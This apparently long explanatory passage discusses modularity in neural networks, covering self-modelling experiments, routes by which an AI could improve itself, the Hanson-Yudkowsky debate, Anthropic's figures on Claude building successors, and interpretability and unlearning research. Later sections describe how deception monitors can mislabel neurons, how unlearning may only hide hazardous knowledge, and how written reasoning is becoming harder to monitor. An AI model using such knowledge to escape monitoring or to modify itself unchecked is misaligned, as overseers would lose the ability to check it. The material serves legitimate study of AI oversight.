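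where w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each task. Both the predicted and the actual activations depend on the network's weights. Training can therefore lower the second term either by making better predictions or by making the activations easier to predict.

The networks became simpler in two ways. The weights in their output layers were less spread out, and they had a lower real log canonical threshold, roughly the number of parameters a network effectively uses. In most cases, the threshold fell further as self-prediction counted for more. Accuracy usually changed little, although the smaller digit networks failed to learn their main task when self-prediction counted the most.

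Premakumar and colleagues removed the self-prediction outputs before they measured complexity, so the networks they compared had the same structure. The simplification was therefore in the parts that did the classifying. Removing a self-model after training would not reverse the changes it had caused elsewhere, so an ablation test could make the self-model look like a small, separate part even if it had shaped the whole network.

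A simpler network is not necessarily more modular, and language models normally have no self-modelling term in their loss. But the experiment shows that self-modelling can shape a network during training, as well as being a function that some part of the network performs.

### A mark for the model's own messages

The closest thing to a dissociation involves a simpler kind of self-model, which distinguishes a model's own messages from other messages. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in a conversation as the model's message, the user's message, or a system message, which usually contains a developer's instructions. In 13 of 25 open models, the internal representation of the model's own message was separate from the other two. Seven of these 13 could also identify their own messages, but none of the other 12 models could.

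The researchers then edited the mark in six models that could recognize their own messages. At each layer, they found the eight directions in which activity differed most between the model's own message and the same text from a user. When they replaced the values for the model's message in these directions with those for the user's, the model claimed to have written the message at most 7% of the time. The reverse edit made the models claim users' messages more often, though the size of the effect varied widely. Throughout, the models correctly answered at least 93% of both the questions about a number in the message and the multiplication problems.

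The mark also affected what some models did. In a guessing game, a message announced that its writer had chosen the secret number. A model that had written the message should let the user guess, and otherwise it should make a guess. Editing the mark could change which role the model took, even though nobody asked who had written the message. This resembles the difference between Aisa and Aileen, because the same announcement should lead to a different action when the model wrote it.

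The mark is specialized and at least partly dissociable, so it is a reasonable candidate for a small module. But the check for other damage from the edits used only two easy kinds of question, so it could have missed some. The edits also changed the model's word-by-word predictions within the message, so these directions do more than support recognition. And the mark records which role the conversation assigns to a text, whether or not the model wrote it, which is much less than a model of the system's own abilities or reasoning.

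The experiments do not support a dedicated faculty for self-modelling. Detecting an injection, naming it, locating it and recognizing a message depend on at least partly different mechanisms, and some of these appear to serve other functions too. Much of a model's processing is also inaccessible to its own reports, and Fodor counted this kind of inaccessibility as a mark of modules. Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe how they do calculations.

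These experiments could have missed a broad faculty. The four domains that Han and colleagues compared did not include self-modelling, so their ablations could not have found neurons for it. Researchers could repeat the method with matched questions about the model itself and about another model whose behaviour it had learned equally well. If the model has a self-modelling faculty, removing certain neurons should harm its answers about itself, across several kinds of question, but not its answers about the other model.

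## What modules would mean for self-improvement

An AI with a faculty for code and a good model of itself would still need a way to change itself. It could take three routes:

1. Editing: the AI changes a part it already has, for example by adjusting the weights of its arithmetic neurons.
2. Replacement: it swaps a part for a better one or adds a new one, such as an extra expert in a mixture of experts.
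3. Building a successor: it writes better training code or prepares better data, and a new model learns from them.

Modules matter most for editing or replacing parts of a network, because anyone who changes one part needs to know what else will change. They matter less when an AI builds a successor, because it doesn't have to change its own network.

### Why separate parts should help

Suppose an AI makes an edit to itself that improves its arithmetic but has an independent 5% chance of harming each of the other abilities that use the same neurons. If two other abilities use them, the edit has about a 90% chance of harming neither. If 50 do, the chance of harming none falls to about 8%. Separate modules would also leave the AI with fewer abilities to test after each edit.

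Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the best-known argument for building complex things from separate parts. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, make watches with 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by phone. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, which falls apart whenever he puts it down unfinished. Hora builds sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 assemblies (100 + 10 + 1), and when he is interrupted he loses only the one he is working on.

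If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part, Tempus gets through 1,000 parts in a row only about 44 times in a million attempts (0.99^1000). Hora gets through ten in a row about 90% of the time. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, corrects the arithmetic. With a chance p of interruption, the average number of steps needed to finish an assembly of k parts is

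steps = ((1 − p)^−k − 1) / p

Simon's figure was about double the correct one because he compared only the work lost to interruptions, and most of Hora's work is not lost. The same formula gives the result for rarer interruptions.

| Chance of interruption per part | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Tempus's time relative to Hora's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | 1,973 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
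| 0.01% | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 |

Hora's method is far better when interruptions are common. It is slightly worse when they are very rare, because he has to join the sub-assemblies as well as the original parts.

In Herbert Simon's parable of the watchmakers, Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. An AI that changes itself faces a similar risk when a change breaks something, but it can save a copy of its weights after every successful change. If a later change fails, the AI loses only that change, even if its network has no modules. Simon concluded that complex systems evolve more quickly when there are stable intermediate forms, and backups provide those. Modules would still help, because the AI has to detect whether a change has broken something, and separate parts would make testing easier.

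An intelligent designer can also make changes that evolution can't. The genetic code uses 64 three-letter words to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so some words are redundant. Yudkowsky (2002) points out in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* that evolution can't give a redundant word a new meaning, because nearly everything built on the old meaning would fail unless millions of other changes happened at once. A designer who understood the system could plan those changes together. A capable AI might therefore need modules less than evolution does.

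A weak AI would need modules more than a strong one. Yudkowsky expected that the less intelligent an AI was, the smaller the parts of itself it could understand. A weak AI would have to begin with small parts whose performance was easy to measure, using measures its programmers supplied.

Dividing a system into parts also has drawbacks. Saltzer notes that it can require more components or rule out a function the system needs. He adds that the right division can be hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones. An AI that reorganized itself around the wrong parts could make later improvements harder.

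### Seed AI and its subsystems

Yudkowsky thought AI researchers had wasted decades looking for a single principle behind intelligence. He described a mind as a "supersystem" of specialized subsystems that depend on one another. In his account, many of these handle internal jobs, such as forming memories, rather than subjects like mathematics. Like Barrett and Kurzban, he used the heart as a comparison.

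Like the heart, many of these subsystems would be specialized but not dissociable, so they would not be modules in the sense used here. An AI might still be able to replace such a subsystem with a better version, but it couldn't learn much about what the subsystem did by switching it off.

A seed AI would start with a complete but primitive set of subsystems and use whatever intelligence they produced to improve them. Yudkowsky distinguished two kinds of self-improvement. In the weak kind, the improver improves the thing it works on but stays the same itself. Human culture is an example, since knowledge has grown enormously while human brains have hardly changed. In the strong kind, each improvement also makes the improver more capable, so it may be able to improve the same part again.

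Yudkowsky compared strong self-improvement to a row of dominoes, which keeps falling only if each one knocks over the next. Suppose each improvement makes possible an average of r further improvements of the same size. If r is 0.5, the total number of improvements, counting the first, is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2. If r is 0.9, the total is 10, and if r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew how capable an AI would have to be for improvement to continue without human help, or how fast it would then go.

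His account also gives a reason why r might be low. He described a many-to-many relation in which each subsystem contributes to several abilities and each ability depends on several subsystems. Better memory might help a little with programming, planning and conversation, but it would not improve programming much if the AI's main weakness was choosing what to build. And even if giving a subsystem more computing power improves an ability, the subsystem may not be able to produce that ability alone.

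The same caution applies to ablation experiments on language models. Removing a group of neurons can ruin the model's arithmetic because the neurons are necessary for it, but enlarging the group might not improve it if some other step limits performance.

The many-to-many relation also has an advantage, since upgrading a widely shared part could improve many abilities at once. Yudkowsky compared the most general abilities to the central squares in chess. But widely shared parts are also the most dangerous to edit, because a mistake there would harm many abilities.

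### How much one upgrade can do

A research cycle might consist of choosing an experiment, writing the code, running it and interpreting the result. If one part of an AI accounts for a fraction f of the time, and that part becomes s times faster, then

speed-up of the whole cycle = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a part takes half the cycle's time and becomes ten times faster, the whole cycle becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast. Even if the part became infinitely fast, the cycle would be only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

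After the upgrade, the unimproved half takes up 91% of the shorter cycle. Making the upgraded part another ten times faster would raise the total speed-up only from 1.8 to 1.98, while doubling the speed of everything else would raise it to 3.3. An AI that kept improving only its best module would soon gain almost nothing, so it would have to work on many parts, including some it found hard to measure or understand.

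The formula assumes that the amount of work stays the same. An AI that became better at choosing experiments might need five cycles instead of 20 to find an improvement, and would then finish in a quarter of the time even if no cycle got shorter. Better judgement could therefore speed up progress more than the share of time spent on judgement suggests.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on architecture and content

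In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Their posts appear in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky emphasized architecture, meaning which subsystems a mind has and how they work together. Hanson thought progress came mainly from accumulating many tools and pieces of content.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that develops tools for improving one another, keeps them to itself, and eventually dominates most industries. The closest real case he knew of was the team led by computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, which in the 1960s built tools meant to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools don't seem to have made it radically more productive,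 even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because useful tools depend on "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a single AI should do better than UberTool.

Yudkowsky's answer was recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work or changes its structure. A computer mouse may help an engineer work, but it doesn't change the engineer's brain. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the idea and didn't see why advantages would build up faster for AIs than for people with tools.

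Much of the disagreement depends on what Hanson called lumpiness, or how much of a system's quality comes from a few crucial choices. An AI that found a better arrangement of its subsystems could suddenly move far ahead if a few choices about architecture matter most, but no single upgrade would do much if thousands of small choices matter about equally. Modules might even favour Hanson's side, because a part that is easy to install in many systems would also be easy for competitors to copy. He expected shared standards and leaked information to keep rivals close together.

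So far, AI progress has looked more like Hanson's description. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Engineers also got capable models without having to design Yudkowsky's set of subsystems. But they didn't have to write the content by hand, because one general training procedure extracted it from text. Yudkowsky's point about recursivity has also become more relevant, since AI now does much of the work of building its successors.

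### What AI companies do now

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on using AI to build its successors. In May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. By September the share was over 90%, according to a stock-market filing summarized in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Daily code per engineer was eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 and over 45 times that level in the third.

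These multiples exaggerate the productivity gain, because more code does not necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic said the eightfold figure was almost certainly an overstatement. As the amount of code grew, human review became a new bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts.

The figures for research are lower. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from about 1% early in the year. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any time.

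Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. In one test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster on average in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

In another project, Claude agents tried to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. They aimed to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not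 transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Evidence about judgement is more mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and had models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, it rated the models' suggestions higher about 20% of the time.

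These results correspond roughly to the later stages of Yudkowsky's account of how a seed AI would develop. In one stage, the AI has taken over much of the work, but the programmers' creativity still drives nearly all the progress. In the next, the AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it. But Yudkowsky was describing an AI that works on its own subsystems, while Claude mostly works on software and experiments outside its own network.

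### From faster work to faster progress

In March 2026, 130 of Anthropic's research staff estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with working without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Progress in AI sped up by much less. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast.

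Researchers disagree about how much faster people would have to work to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about 5 times as fast, and quotes an Anthropic estimate that implies about 40 times.

The formula for one upgrade shows that the large gap between factors of 5 and 40 could come from a modest disagreement about how much of the research cycle is human work. If working 5 times as fast doubles the pace, human work must account for about 63% of the cycle, with the rest going to things like waiting for experiments to run. If doubling the pace takes a factor of 40, the share is about 51%. At 50% or less, no increase in working speed would double the pace. The real relationship is surely more complicated, but the formula shows why a huge rise in the amount of code can go with a much smaller rise in progress.

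Self-improvement doesn't require modules inside Claude, but it does benefit from modular software, since an agent can rewrite and test one part of a training program without rewriting the others. Saltzer points out that dividing a system into parts also makes delegation possible, which matters when thousands of agents are working at once. Small experiments help for similar reasons, since an agent can train a small model with one change and see its effect before anyone pays for a large training run.

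A successor that starts from new weights doesn't keep the old model's modules, so improvements to those modules could be lost, while improvements to code and data carry over. Building successors can also be strong self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense, because each new model may be better at building the next.

### What would show that editing and replacement matter

The closest experiments so far, described in earlier sections, leave the question open. Tomaszewski's self-modifying network did about as well as a simpler method. Shi and colleagues recombined parts of a network but did the routing themselves. Bhandari and colleagues gained no clear advantage from training only the components linked to a skill.

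To show that editing matters, an AI would have to choose a part of itself, change it, and improve one ability without harming others. The improvement should be larger than the AI gets by changing the same number of randomly chosen weights, and larger than developers get by using the same amount of computing for ordinary further training. The second standard is harder to meet because gradient descent already improves networks without anyone knowing where their abilities are.

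Comparing EMO with the standard model trained alongside it could help test whether modules make editing easier. Researchers could ask one AI to improve both models at biology, giving it the same computing budget for each and letting it change only a few experts in each. If modules help, EMO should gain more in biology and lose less in other subjects.

To replace a part, the AI could train a new one separately or take one from another model. If the new part worked with little further training, AIs could pass improved parts from one generation to the next, and those parts would accumulate much as Hanson's tools do. But if the rest of the network had to relearn how to use the new part, replacement would have little advantage over ordinary training.

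To show that an AI's edits make it better at finding further edits, researchers could then give the original AI and the edited one the same time and computing power to find the next edit, and compare the results over several rounds. Even small gains could matter if they continued, because an AI can make an edit much faster than a company can train a new model. If edits made an AI's research 1% faster every day, it would be about 2.4 times as fast after 90 days.

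## What modules would mean for interpretability

When an AI edits itself or people retrain it, someone has to check how the changes affect its behaviour. Interpretability research tries to make such checks possible by working out how a network's parts produce its behaviour. If a network had modules, researchers could study them one at a time.

### Counting interactions

A network of n units has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of units, so 1,000 units have 499,500 possible pairwise interactions. If the units form ten isolated groups of 100, each group has 4,950 pairs, which leaves a researcher 49,500 pairs to examine, or 90% fewer. The reduction is larger for three-way interactions, which fall from about 166 million to 1.6 million.

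Groups that work together also need links between them. Ten links between each of the 45 pairs of groups would add only 450 interactions. But if every unit could affect every unit in the other groups, researchers would again have to study all 450,000 pairs of units in different groups. The saving therefore depends on sparse connections between groups, which modules as defined here need not have. For example, the specialized neurons that Han and colleagues found could still affect one another.

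A small group can also be hard to understand. The AI Safety Camp team described earlier noted that people use concepts such as whiskers and face shape to explain how to recognize a cat, and asked whether a network's modules correspond to concepts like these. If they don't, a researcher who divides a network into ten modules still has to work out what each one does.

### Goals as separable parts

The team was especially interested in goals. When people reason abstractly, they seem to keep what they want partly separate from what they believe and how they plan. If a trained system's goals also formed a separate part, developers might read that part to learn what the system was pursuing, and might also change it without changing the system's knowledge and skills. If training didn't already produce such a part, the team hoped that knowing which pressures create modules would show developers how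 to encourage one.

A thermostat has such a part, a target temperature setting that anyone can read or change without touching the thermometer or the heater. But a system can pursue a goal without storing it anywhere. A robot with two light sensors, each wired to drive the wheel on the opposite side, turns towards a lamp even though no part of it represents the lamp as a target. The two wires determine both the robot's goal and how it reaches it.

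A language model could be more like the robot. Its training lacks the frequent changes of goal that separated the parts of Kashtan and Alon's circuits, so little in its training would keep its goal separate from everything else. A model might also have no single goal, only different tendencies learned in different situations.

Even a model with a clear goal would have to draw on its knowledge to represent that goal. Keeping a patient healthy, for example, requires a concept of health. The separable part of the goal might then be little more than a pointer to that concept. A researcher who found the pointer would still have to work out what the concept includes, and a developer who edited the concept would also change the model's medical knowledge.

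He and colleagues similarly ask whether a model's intention to deceive and its representation of the truth are located in particular parts of the network or spread across it. Finding the location would only partly explain the deception. They borrow three levels of explanation from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system computes, which steps it uses and which physical parts carry them out. A cash register, for instance, computes sums, but it could do so with decimal or binary numbers, and with gears or silicon chips. Someone who had found the chip would still not know that it computes sums or which number system it uses.

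### The dispute over single neurons

To read a goal or any other part of a network, researchers need units they can understand. In 2023, many thought neurons were the wrong units. Anthropic (2023) explained that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

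The leading explanation was superposition. A network with more concepts than neurons could give each concept its own direction in the neurons' activity, as in the earlier example of three quantities that share two neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to represent the activity using a few items from a much longer list, and studied those items instead of the neurons.

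Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread that evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. In another famous case, a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata found that no later neuron reads that combination.

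Inception's last layer had seemed especially hard to understand, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design features that help deep layers learn, and found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. In smaller versions, the neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. Under superposition, having fewer neurons should instead have forced unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

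Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. Many apparent mixtures of unrelated jobs can be explained by the neuron's history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

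Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is rough, because it depends on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from another Qwen model, a mixture of experts. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

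The older way to describe a neuron is by the texts that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) also examines what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look like an arbitrary mixture, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

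Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described with as few active units using neurons as using sparse autoencoders. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that concepts may still overlap, as the older view held, in the lists of numbers that pass between layers. Those lists need much more compression than the neurons do. The same overlap among neurons would cause too much interference.

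Others doubt that the new results change much. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's post little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. These criticisms are mostly about how much the result helps us understand models. But researchers at different organizations, using different methods, found that most neurons they examined have an effect that a person can describe, though Cammarata's exact percentage is less certain.

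### Why readable neurons are not modules

A neuron can have one describable role in many unrelated tasks. Removing the "John" neuron might harm answers about both computer security and the Bible, so it doesn't belong to a module for either subject. Individual facts aren't confined to single neurons either. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these generally represent related concepts.

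Understanding each neuron also doesn't reduce the number of interactions between neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their prediction loss may rise by at most 2.9%, the same limit as in the Goodfire experiment. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. With about 20 times as many needed neurons, the number of pairs rose about 400 times, to 41 billion. Most of those pairs may not interact in any important way, but knowing what each neuron does is not enough to tell which ones do.

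A layer can also have separate functions without selective units, as the rotated layer described earlier did. Cammarata grants that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Readable neurons can be useful even without modules. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that models had learned in further training. These uses require a unit that reliably indicates a behaviour, even if other parts of the network also help produce it.

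### Training networks to be easier to take apart

Developers could also train networks so that their parts are easier to separate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network, gradually lowering the number until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others.

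The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other unit fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss. Removing a circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely harmed performance on its task.

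The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark.

A circuit for closing nested lists allowed a stronger test of understanding, because the explanation of how it works predicted a new error instead of only fitting the examples used to find it. The circuit estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A longer list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list as if it were flat. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

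Among sparse models of the same size, those with fewer nonzero weights were easier to interpret but predicted text less well. Larger models improved on both counts, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult. Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The researchers have also begun training sparse models to imitate existing ordinary ones, with a translator between the two at each layer, but these results are preliminary.

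Small circuits aren't necessarily modules, because they can overlap. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these sparse models have individual explanations, unlike the weights in ordinary models. But it notes that a single weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways. To show that a circuit is a module, researchers would have to remove it and find that the model still performs other tasks.

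Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, had a different aim, which was to make one kind of knowledge easy to remove. They set aside some neurons and attention heads for a subject before training, then treated texts in three ways:

- Texts labelled as being about the subject changed only the reserved units.
- Texts labelled as being about something else ran with the reserved units switched off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them.
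- Texts with uncertain labels trained the whole network as usual.

In a test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish, then set the weights of these units to zero after training. During training, Spanish texts without labels still mostly changed the reserved units, which matters because labels for real training data are often wrong. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network in larger models, though even the largest had only 64 million parameters.

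The main experiment removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. At equal performance on other subjects, this model was worse at biology than models trained without the articles labelled as biology. The reserved units can absorb some of the biology in texts about other subjects, which remains in the training data when the labelled articles are left out. The method needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

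*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixtures of experts. Training on hazardous text updates only designated experts and the router, while general text must pass through the original experts. The attention heads and other shared parts stay frozen. The design relies on the original experts gradually losing their hazardous knowledge because general text no longer reinforces it.

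Both methods require developers to choose in advance which knowledge to isolate. They also let developers remove a part of the network without revealing how it works. For example, a developer could switch off the biology units without knowing how they represent a cell.

### Mislabelled parts and hidden abilities

When researchers label part of a network based on a few tests, that part may also do things the label doesn't cover. Suppose they find neurons active when a model lies in a role-playing game, and label them "deception". If the neurons actually respond to fiction, a monitor that relies on them will raise alarms over novels and miss lies in business emails. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that a major purpose of interpretability is to explain and anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. A label that fits the texts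 used to choose it may fail in those situations.

A neuron description can score well in a test and still produce mostly false alarms in ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a description of each neuron, which another model used to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The predictions were 95% accurate when the test compared passages that activate a neuron with random text. Suppose a description leads to the wrong prediction for 5% of the passages that activate the neuron and 5% of those that don't, and the neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000. In ordinary text, the description would produce about 50 false alarms for every correct detection.

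Researchers can check a label by testing it on a broad sample of text and on cases that distinguish it from competing labels, such as honest characters in fiction and lies in ordinary correspondence. Gao and colleagues examined the units in their quotation circuit across all the training text and found that some but not all had a single meaning throughout. Ablation is a further check if researchers measure many abilities besides the one named in the label.

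A network may also keep an ability after losing the part that seemed to contain it. It might have a second copy, or removing the part might only block the usual way of reaching the knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

One check is to train the ability back into the model and compare how long this takes with how long a model that never had the ability takes to learn it. Shilov and colleagues did this for biology. The table shows how much biology text each model needed to return to normal performance.

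| Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method used after training | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Reserved units, set to zero after training | 92 million |

The model treated with RMU relearned biology so quickly that much of the knowledge had probably survived. The model with reserved units took as long to relearn it as the model with the strictest data filtering, which suggests that removing those units removed most of the knowledge. Slow relearning doesn't prove that no knowledge remains, because a different prompt or training method might recover it faster. Testers should therefore try several of each.

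Finally, a part may affect a model's behavior without appearing in the model's reports about itself. This can happen if the rest of the network can't access the part's intermediate steps, whether or not the part is encapsulated. Training with reserved units might increase this risk. Most of the network learns from texts that it processes with those units switched off, so it would have fewer chances to learn to report what they do.

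Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how they solve problems. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on methods that inspect activations directly.

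To test whether a model's reports cover a particular part, researchers could change that part's activity while keeping the text the same, as in the concept injection experiments. They could then compare how the change affects the model's behaviour and its explanation. If the behaviour changes but the explanation doesn't, they should monitor the part's activity directly rather than rely on the model's reports about it.
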